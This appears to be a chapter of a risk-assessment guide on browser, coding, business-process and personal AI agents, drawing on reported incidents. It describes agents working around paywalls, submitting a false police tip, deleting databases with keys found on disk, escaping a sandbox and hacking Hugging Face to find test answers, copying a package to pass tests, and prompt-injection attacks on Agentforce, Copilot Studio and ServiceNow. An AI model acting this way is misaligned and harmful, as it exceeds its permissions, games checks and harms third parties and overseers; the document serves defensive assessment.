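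Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In a third, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. In the fourth, it submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency.

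Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks, and customers want some persistence. A person who reaches a payment page generally understands that the owner wants money before handing over the data, but an agent may treat the page as another obstacle, like a slow connection or a broken link.

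The false tip to the Philadelphia police, described earlier, went wrong in a different way. The test let the model choose its task, and on a page with a tip form, the obvious task is to submit a tip. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although Bot Mutiny notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Leaving them empty complied with the instruction not to enter personal data.

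The test's list of prohibited actions left out form submissions, and any such list covers only what its author thought of. Blocking every form would be too strict, since many sites use forms for their search boxes. A better rule might allow submissions only on named sites, or restrict the agent to copies of web pages where submissions don't reach the real site. In a separate case, Fortune reported that a Claude model submitted forms on an unnamed government website "instead of stopping before submission", which suggests that instructions alone are not enough.

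The model sent the tip on 18 July, but nobody outside Anthropic noticed it until Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A spam filter had stopped the tip, but Anthropic did not control the filter and could not have relied on it to block the message.

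Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A company without such records would probably never learn that its agent had submitted a false report. For a browser agent, the log should include the address of every page it opened and the contents of every form it sent.

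An assessor can't work out from the report how often this happens because, as Rijo points out, it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It was still reviewing a larger set of transcripts when it published, so the known cases may not be the worst. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic plans to restore access once it has confirmed that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and says the new tools blocked every case in the report.

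A browser agent needs web access, but a company can often limit it to the sites its job requires. An agent that checks delivery times with four suppliers, for example, needs only those suppliers' websites. The software that enforces the limit should check where each request ends up as well as the address the model supplied, because a shortened link can redirect to any site.

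## Coding agents

Coding agents write and run their own programs, which makes them much harder to confine than a browser agent that a company can limit to four suppliers' websites. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor read and edit a project's files and run commands to check the result. On an ordinary developer's machine, this gives them access to nearly everything the developer can reach, though users tend to think of it as access to the project.

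### Why a command line gives general access

A command line is a text window in which each typed line runs a program. Those programs can copy files, install software and open network connections with the permissions of the logged-in user. The single entry "run command" in an agent's list of tools therefore covers almost anything the machine can do.

Blocking most commands gives limited protection if the agent can still edit files. Suppose a company allows only one command, which runs the project's tests. Tests are code, so the agent could write one that deletes the developer's documents, and the permitted command would then delete them. The harness can check the command's name, but the command's effect depends on what the files contain. A reliable limit has to be enforced outside the harness, for example by running the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the documents.

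A coding agent starts work in the project folder but can also delete files outside it. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three items to delete but also accidentally included the user's entire home folder.

### How harm spreads beyond the machine

Developers' machines usually hold keys for code-hosting sites, cloud services and databases, often in plain files so that scripts can use them. An agent that can read those files can use the keys. The access entries on the profile form should include every service that a key on the machine opens, even services nobody meant the agent to use.

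Most software depends on hundreds of packages, which are ready-made components written by other people. Installing a package can immediately run its author's code with the developer's permissions. One risk that Liu and colleagues list for coding assistants is that a model may invent a plausible package name, which an attacker can then register and fill with malicious code.

A bad change to a shared repository, which stores a project's code and history, can reach colleagues' machines, then the automated systems that build and release the software, and finally the customers. A repository can also expose an agent to malicious instructions, because many coding agents read configuration files that come with the project. Liu and colleagues cite an attack, disclosed by the company Pillar Security, in which hidden characters in such files manipulated the output of Copilot and Cursor. A developer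 who reviewed the file on screen would not have seen them.

### Four deployments

The ARC framework's extension for coding assistants distinguishes four ways to deploy them. The table gives the risk tier that Liu and colleagues expect for each.

| Deployment | What the agent can do | What the person does | Expected tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggest code, without changing files or running anything | Accepts or ignores each suggestion | Low |
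| File-level agent | Edit files and run commands that read information | Approves the agent's actions | Medium |
| Autonomous multi-step agent | Carry out work lasting 30 minutes or more | May see only the result, since the agent may skip approvals | Medium to high |
| Production-connected agent | Reach production, cloud or regulated systems | Depends on the settings | High |

Autocomplete has very little access that could be abused. It reads the code near the cursor, and perhaps more of the project, and changes nothing until the programmer accepts a suggestion. The main risks are that it sends confidential code to the vendor and that the programmer accepts insecure code.

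A file-level agent can edit the project's files. It can also read much more, which may be a greater risk than the editing if the folder contains access keys. The programmer still approves its actions, but a command is harder to judge than a line of code because its effects may not appear on the screen.

A programmer can turn a coding assistant into an autonomous multi-step agent by changing one setting, without giving it more access. This increases its autonomy, because the programmer no longer sees most steps before they take effect. An early mistake can affect half an hour of later work, and the programmer then has to find it in a large set of finished code changes.

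The fourth deployment gives an agent access to production, the live systems that customers use. An agent can have this access at any level of autonomy, so the fourth deployment is not simply a more independent version of the third. Even an agent that asks before every command can hold a key to the customer database. Anthropic describes what its coding agents attempted with this level of access before an automated check blocked them. One tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

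Liu and colleagues use the deployment to check an assessor's choice of autonomy level, not to calculate the final score. The expected tier is only a guide. For example, they score an autocomplete tool as medium rather than low because it keeps context during a session and may see confidential source code.

An assessor can usually categorize a coding agent by checking the permission settings to see whether a person approves each action, and by searching the machine for keys to see whether the agent can access production. The search results often differ from the team's own description of the agent's access.

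### Misuse: the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The operators chose the targets and misled the model about the purpose of the work. The agent then did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

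Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations, and worked with the authorities. It also expanded its detection systems and published the case in November.

The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of the work the agent did, and it doesn't measure the quality of that work. Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators could not trust its results without checking them. Even so, the campaign needed far less human labour than a similar one would have without an agent.

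Most controls that a customer can add would not have helped in this case, because the customers were the attackers. A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on, but these users wanted to harm other people's machines. The developer was better placed to notice the misuse because it could compare activity across accounts. A company assessing its own coding agent faces a smaller version of this problem, since its employees could misuse the agent. It needs to log the commands employees have the agent run and limit which networks the agent can reach.

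### Hijacking: flaws in the coding tools

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months examining AI coding tools and in December 2025 disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products. He named them "IDEsaster", after the integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which programmers work. SC Media reports that the flaws affect GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Junie and Windsurf, among others, and could expose data or let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

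Many of these editors were designed before agents were added to them, on the assumption that a person would choose which files to open and which settings to change. Marzouk argues that the developers who added agents did not reconsider whether the editor's existing features were dangerous. A feature that was harmless when a programmer used it could become useful to an attacker who had hijacked the agent.

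In *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*, BeyondMachines reports that the research led to 24 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and to security advisories from vendors including Amazon Web Services. It advises users to update their tools, require approval for every action, and work only with trusted repositories.

Updating is clearly right, but the other advice is harder to follow because developers of open-source software review code from strangers as part of the job, and a trusted repository can contain an untrusted bug report. The total is the number of flaws that a researcher found, not the number of attacks on customers, so it doesn't measure how often attackers hijack coding agents. It does show that the problem affected more than one vendor.

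Assessors need to know whether the agent can edit the settings that control the code editor or the agent itself. If it can, an instruction hidden in a project might get the agent to remove a restriction before doing anything else. Those settings should be stored where the agent has no write access.

### Error: the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The deletion took nine seconds, and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

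The agent had been working on a problem in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found a Railway key on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume in production. Railway offered keys limited to a single project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Customers had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but a command sent directly to its programming interface took effect at once.

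The deletion made the backups look unavailable, so early reports said they were gone too, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway, which also keeps separate disaster backups, recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, as described in its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026).

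Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. This seems right about prevention. A better model might have made the mistake less likely, but a project-level key for staging would have made it impossible, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no keys on the disk. The fixed tools limit what an agent can do through that connection, but an agent with a command line can bypass it and use any other key it finds, as one did at PocketOS. His claim that an agent connected this way can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong, and the old keys have to be removed as well.

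### Overreach in a test: the Hugging Face episode

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit flaws in software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

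The sandbox's only opening was an internal service for installing packages, which could reach the internet. The models exploited flaws in the service to escape the sandbox, and also used it to pass messages between agents that were meant to work separately. They then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's finding of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

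Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen the agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed.

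Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they continued for days because they considered it insufficient.

OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It later announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet access and much more monitoring of models' written reasoning. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the incident prompted new calls for curbs on the technology.

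The test asked for hacking and the usual safeguards were off, so we can't infer from it how often a company's coding agent will attack a stranger. But OpenAI also found related behaviour in ordinary programming work. During training, one agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy.

Many company sandboxes allow package installs, because software is hard to build without them, and an assessor should record that permission as a network connection. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish, because if only a passing test counts as success, a persistent agent has a reason to look for a way to pass in places it shouldn't.

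### Why many coding errors are easy to undo

Despite these four cases, programming has better protection against mistakes than most office work, because programmers built tools to catch their own errors before they had agents.

Tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what the programmer expects, so many errors appear within minutes. Version control, usually Git, records each saved state of the project. An agent can work on a separate copy of the code, a colleague can read exactly which lines it changed, and the team can restore the old version if the new one fails. A sandbox limits the damage the agent's commands can do. With these safeguards, repairing a function that an agent has broken takes at most an afternoon, whereas a business-process agent that sends a hundred wrong letters can't undo the mistake in the same way.

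Version control and session logs can help with recovery even after a serious accident. In August 2026, an agent testing a deletion script wiped programmer Sebastien Guillemot's development machine. Guillemot reported in *Bad news* (2026) that many of the files were on GitHub and that others survived elsewhere, including in the agent's session logs.

### Where the protection ends

Version control can restore only committed files, and only if the repository's history survives. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing links to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, and critics pointed to the lack of a remote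 backup. The history needs a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite.

Restoring code also doesn't undo effects outside the code, such as deleted rows in a live database, a package that customers have installed, or a leaked key. The team has to deal with each of these separately, by restoring a backup, warning customers or replacing the key. Connecting an agent to production therefore increases the risk sharply, because the same mistake can now have effects that the programmers' tools can't reverse.

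Tests miss whatever their writers did not think to check, which often includes security. Liu and colleagues cite research by Pearce and others in which about 40% of the programs that Copilot generated for security-relevant tasks contained vulnerabilities. That research tested a much older tool, so the rate probably doesn't hold for current agents. A controlled study by Perry and others may be less dated because it examined how people work with AI. Developers with AI help wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. An agent can also edit the tests, so a reviewer should look at changes to them first.

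Finally, users can turn off the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when people gave Codex full access, without the sandbox or an automated review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

### Why users switch approvals off

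People who turn off approvals may have sensible reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that approving every action stopped users from starting a large task and walking away. Being able to do that is much of the reason to buy an autonomous agent. The sandbox is safer, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure it for each new capability. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had either bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about commands.

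Many people also come to approve prompts by reflex, and Anthropic measured the effect with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

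The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real developers may do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. (These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions would be different, and users who choose auto mode may do different work.)

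Other developers are replacing approval prompts with automated review. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Automated review still misses some dangerous commands, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

An assessor should work out what a coding agent could do if nobody read its approval prompts, and accept the deployment only if the other limits on the agent are good enough. Approval is still worth requiring for a few actions, such as releasing software or changing a live database. A developer will probably read two requests a week, but not fifty in an afternoon.

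## Business-process agents

Business-process agents do routine company work, such as sorting support tickets, updating customer records and chasing late payments. They often act without human approval, and most of this work has nothing like the tests and version control that catch a coding agent's mistakes.

### How a company builds one

Most platforms for these agents don't require any programming. Eight of the 13 enterprise products that Staufer and colleagues examined have a visual canvas, where an employee places boxes on a diagram and joins them with arrows. Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to handle enquiries from the company's website. She might build it like this:

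1. She picks a trigger, so that the agent starts whenever someone submits the enquiry form.
2. She adds a connector to the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of the company's contacts, deals and correspondence.
3. She adds a box in which a model reads the enquiry, looks up the sender and estimates what the deal is worth.
4. She lets the model update the customer's record and send a reply.
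5. She adds a rule that sends any deal worth more than £50,000 to a person.

The box in step 5 contains ordinary software, which always treats the same figure in the same way. But the figure comes from the model in step 3, so an enquiry that tricks the model into a low estimate also gets past the rule. An assessor reading a canvas should mark every box that contains a model, then check which fixed rules depend on a model's output.

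### Why autonomy jumps when the agent goes live

While the manager is building the agent, she works at L1 or L2, making nearly every decision herself, perhaps with suggestions from an AI helper. Once she switches the agent on, it usually runs at L3 to L5. The model and tools may be the same as before, but a run that starts when a form arrives may have no user.

Testing on the canvas can therefore make the agent seem safer than it is. The manager tries a few enquiries of her own, watches each result, and stops if something looks odd. After launch, anyone can send an enquiry at any hour, and her one decision to let the agent update records covers thousands of updates she will never see.

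A platform setting can override an approval step that a builder has added to an agent. AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, describes one such setting in ServiceNow, a platform for handling staff requests and IT problems. The setting is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, any agent with one tool that runs without approval will run all its tools that way, including those its builder marked as supervised. An assessor who checked only the individual tools could record an approval step that no longer works.

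### How much autonomy companies actually grant

The AI Agent Index rated each platform's most capable agents, but the ones companies use may have less autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents in use in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments.

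Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It decides how to do each task but can't reorder the tasks or add another. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox.

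These agents seem to have considerably less autonomy than their platforms allow. However, the survey reached people mainly through the researchers' professional networks and events, and it covered every kind of agent, including some for software work. It also ended in autumn 2025, and models can now work alone for much longer. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

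The number of steps is a weak guide to harm, because an agent can change a supplier's bank details in one step. A person may also intervene late. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in overnight batches. If nobody checks the work until morning, one misunderstanding could already have affected every case in the batch.

### HubSpot Breeze and the split of responsibility

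HubSpot sells CRM software, and its Breeze product lets customers build agents by filling in fields in a ready-made prompt. Staufer and colleagues use Breeze as their case study of an enterprise agent builder. They rate it L1 to L3 during design and L5 when a change in the data triggers the agent. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents triggered this way can work in the background without approval.

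Responsibility for a Breeze agent is divided. HubSpot supplies the templates and tools and automatically selects one of OpenAI's models, while the customer writes the instructions and chooses the trigger and permissions. HubSpot can't foresee every use, such as a clinic that has its agent reply to patients. The clinic, in turn, can't inspect how the model behaves. HubSpot's software could also switch to a different model without the clinic knowing, and the clinic's earlier tests might then no longer apply.

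Suppose the agent offers 300 people a discount they don't qualify for. HubSpot could show that its tools did what the settings allowed, and the business using the agent could show that its instructions were reasonable. The fault would lie in how this model interpreted these instructions, and perhaps nobody tested that combination.

HubSpot's public evidence doesn't fill this gap. Breeze has compliance documents covering SOC 2, a standard for auditing how a company protects data, and the privacy laws GDPR and HIPAA. PacketLabs tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Such audits are useful evidence about how HubSpot stores data and manages its staff's access, but they don't normally cover what a customer's own agent will do with an ambiguous email.

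Other platforms leave similar work to the customer. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandbox or other containment. The platforms also generally leave the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. An assessor should ask who tested the finished agent with its actual instructions, tools and data. If neither the platform vendor nor the customer did, the customer will have to.

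### Are they safer or riskier than other agents?

Business-process agents are arguably safer than browser or coding agents. Most have a short list of permitted actions, whereas a browser agent can try any website and a coding agent can run almost any command. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's focus on internal databases as a "natural sandbox" that limits its effect on the outside world. Companies can also apply their existing rules for access to records to agents. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited what their agents could do. One agent could only write bug reports for engineers and could not touch the live system, and another had the same permissions as the employee using it.

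Business-process agents may be riskier because no user is present to notice a strange action. Several agents may also share one service account, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them acted. And although the data they use sits in the company's own systems, strangers write much of what a company stores about its customers.

In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and the interviewed teams prioritised quality over security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have since advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many of these deployments would already fall outside that advice.

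Published flaws in three large platforms give some evidence about which case is stronger.

### Customer text as a way in

Salesforce's Agentforce platform runs agents on a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers use a feature called Web-to-Lead, which saves each enquiry submitted through a public website form as a record of a possible customer, known as a lead. Anyone can fill in these forms, and researchers have used them to break into Agentforce at least three times.

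Noma Security reported the first flaw, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could put instructions in the form, and an agent that later processed the lead could send customer data out. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed it by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

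In the second attack, the agent treated text from a lead form as trusted instructions and sent lead data out by email (Security Boulevard, *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*, 2026).

The third, SalesBleed, became public in September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. An attacker can have the agent look up a name that contains stolen data, and the lookup reaches a server the attacker controls even if the agent never opens a page. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that attackers could also use Agentforce to post phishing messages in a company's Slack, and that Salesforce has fixed the flaws.

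The entry point was much the same in each attack, but the data left by a different route. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't stop data from leaving by email, and blocking email still leaves DNS open. As with Comet, a fix for one attack doesn't show that the entry point is safe.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio had a similar flaw. Text in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to do anything, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* notes that the platform's defences detected the leak but did not block it. It helps to ask whether a vendor's "threat detection" stops an action or only creates an alert.

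### Trust between cooperating agents

A short list of tools protects a company only if the agent can't borrow tools from other agents. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, showed how this can fail in ServiceNow's Now Assist. In outline, his demonstration went like this:

1. A user who may create support tickets, but not read other people's, writes a ticket containing hidden instructions.
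2. An administrator asks an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent's job is only to read and summarise.
3. The instructions tell it to copy the text of a restricted ticket, and to find another agent if it can't do this itself.
4. The platform's coordinating software finds an agent that can edit records and gives it the task.
5. The second agent copies the restricted text into the first user's ticket, where that user can read it.

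ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access rules also worked as designed, but they applied the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which a second agent did what the first couldn't. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary user the administrator role.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he agreed that this "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default settings. Agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel automatically join one team and can find each other, often without administrators realising. He recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams.

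An assessor who looked only at the categorising agent would probably have recorded that it could read tickets and change very little. If an agent can call on others, its access entries should include the tools of every agent it can reach. The attacker in this demonstration had an account, but a company that turns customers' emails into tickets may give outsiders the same opportunity.

### An ordinary flaw made worse by an agent

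AppOmni reported the most serious of the ServiceNow flaws on 23 October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. Some of the links between outside software and ServiceNow's agents used the same secret for every customer. Anyone who knew the secret and an employee's email address could pose as that employee without a password or a second login check, and without fooling a model. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

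By itself, the impersonation would have been a fairly small problem, because an attacker could send messages to support staff in someone else's name but couldn't see the replies. It became much worse because ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create almost any kind of record, including user accounts. An attacker posing as an administrator could tell this agent to create a new account with full administrative rights.

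The example agent came with the software, whether or not customers had a use for it. Costello also found that an active agent could run even if nobody had made it available in a chat channel. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the agent. An inventory of a company's agents should therefore come from the platform's list of active agents, since employees can't report agents they have never used.

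### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers found all of these flaws, and none is known to have led to a theft. STAR Labs lists the Copilot Studio flaw as not exploited, and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports no known exploitation of BodySnatcher. The OECD incident database entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) concerns since-patched vulnerabilities that Capsule Security discovered in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, although its headline can suggest that data was stolen.

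Thieves have also taken records from customers of the same platforms without needing to hijack an agent. The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) describes an attacker who collected records for more than a year from portals whose settings let guests see too much.

Hijacking is still a real risk. Criminals may prefer open portals because they are easier targets, but this could change as companies close them. A hijacked agent also leaves less obvious evidence, because it uses a legitimate account to do things that resemble its normal work. Still, an assessor with limited time should probably start with the ordinary permissions on the records, because thieves are known to exploit them and tightening them also limits what a hijacked agent could leak.

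On this evidence, the argument that these agents are safer holds up when software enforces narrow permissions and the agent can't call on more powerful agents, but not when the argument relies on the data being internal or on the vendor's certificates. The large platforms' default settings have often been closer to the riskier case.

### The procurement agent

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical procurement agent that an attacker reaches through a minor tool. The example shows how several weaknesses can combine. Most of the damage comes from decisions the company made before the attack.

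The first decision is how much access to give the agent, which approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent, so a tool that is added later and seems low-risk ends up connected to an agent that can approve payments.

The damage then spreads because other agents have come to rely on what the procurement agent produces. For example, one of them might compare each invoice with the contract before payment. If the attacker has already raised the price in the contract, a fraudulent invoice will match it. The invoice check is not independent of the procurement agent, because it relies entirely on a document that the procurement agent can change.

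Finally, the attack takes longer to discover because the attacker's changes look like the agent's normal work in the logs. To expose it, the logs would also need to record which request or tool led to each action.

Each weakness makes the others worse. Broad access would do less harm if the agent checking invoices had its own copy of the agreed prices, and misleading logs would matter less if the agent could only recommend payments. An assessor who scores privilege, trust and logging separately, and finds each one tolerable, could miss how much greater the risk is when they combine. It helps to pick one harmful outcome, such as a payment to a false supplier, and trace everything that would have to fail for it to happen and stay hidden.

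The same guidance describes a support agent that keeps using old authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling tool. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another example, which involves no attacker, several agents share the work of approving a payment, one of them makes a mistake, and the separate logs don't show which. These examples are invented, so they show how a failure could unfold but not how often it happens.

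### Ordinary mistakes

Plain errors may cause most of the harm from business-process agents, and they are harder to study than attacks because companies rarely publish them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, the August 2026 study of workplace agents, tried to anticipate these errors. The researchers took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write up to five ways an agent could cause harm in each. The model also labelled the resulting 8,356 scenarios by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

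The largest category was erroneous actions, with 30.6% of the scenarios. In most of these, the agent misread data or a person's intention, or gave bad advice as a result. Invented facts, the error people often associate with language models, accounted for only 0.7% of all scenarios. The second-largest category, at 21.3%, was capability erosion, in which workers gradually lose skills. Mostly they lost the habit of questioning and checking what the agent produced.

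About 70% of the erroneous actions and 97% of the capability erosion came from scenarios where the agent assisted a worker, so the overall figures don't directly apply to agents that run alone. In scenarios where the agent replaced the worker, erroneous actions were still the most common, at roughly 780, followed by operational failures at about 620.

The researchers asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate how plausible scenarios about their own jobs were, and the average score was 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings covered only about 100 of the 8,356 scenarios. A plausible scenario can also be very rare, and the researchers warn that their percentages describe the collection of scenarios, not how often these harms occur in real workplaces.

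The choice of model and prompt clearly affected the results. None of the generated scenarios fell into the geopolitical and security risk category, which came entirely from real incidents. Anyone planning controls from the generated scenarios alone could easily overlook attacks like those on Agentforce. The study is more useful as a checklist of possible mistakes than as a guide to which ones to spend the most money preventing.

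Pan and colleagues found that real errors may go unnoticed when a team has nothing like a programmer's tests to catch them. The team behind the insurance-approval agent, for example, learns of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and monitoring.

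A company can check for both agent errors and fading staff skills by regularly giving staff a random sample of real cases without showing them the agent's answers. Differences between the two sets of answers reveal mistakes that nobody has complained about yet. If the staff find the cases much harder than they did a year earlier, they may no longer be able to check the agent's work or take over when it stops.

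## Always-on personal agents and agents that make payments

A company can appoint an administrator to watch its business-process agents, but an always-on personal agent usually has only its owner to watch it, and the owner may be asleep while it works. The AI Agent Index's three categories are a poor fit for always-on personal agents because one product can chat, browse, run commands and start work when an email arrives. They are also a poor fit for agents that make payments, because an agent in any category might make purchases. The ARC framework, however, does have a type for transaction agents.

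### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It launched in November 2025, according to TechSpot, and spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot.

OpenClaw's main part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. When the owner sends a message from an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, the gateway combines it with the chat history, the agent's skills and a list of permitted tools, then passes everything to a model (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Only the gateway has to be local, although people often call OpenClaw a local agent. If the owner chooses a model such as Claude or Gemini, the text goes to the provider's servers.

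The agent can also work without a new message from its owner. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* gives the example of an agent that watches a mailbox for suppliers' security notices and alerts its owner on Telegram when one names a product the owner uses.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) groups these with the agent's skills and the files that set its identity and behaviour, because the gateway loads all of them in every session and the agent can rewrite them as it learns. An outsider's instruction that gets into one of these files can therefore affect every later session. Because the files can change, the agent may also be following different instructions next month from the ones an assessor read. It is worth keeping a dated copy of the files to compare with the current ones at the next review.

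A skill combines a tool with instructions for using it. Owners can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone with a GitHub account can publish them. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that an agent can also add skills to itself, so a list of the skills its owner chose may not include every skill it has.

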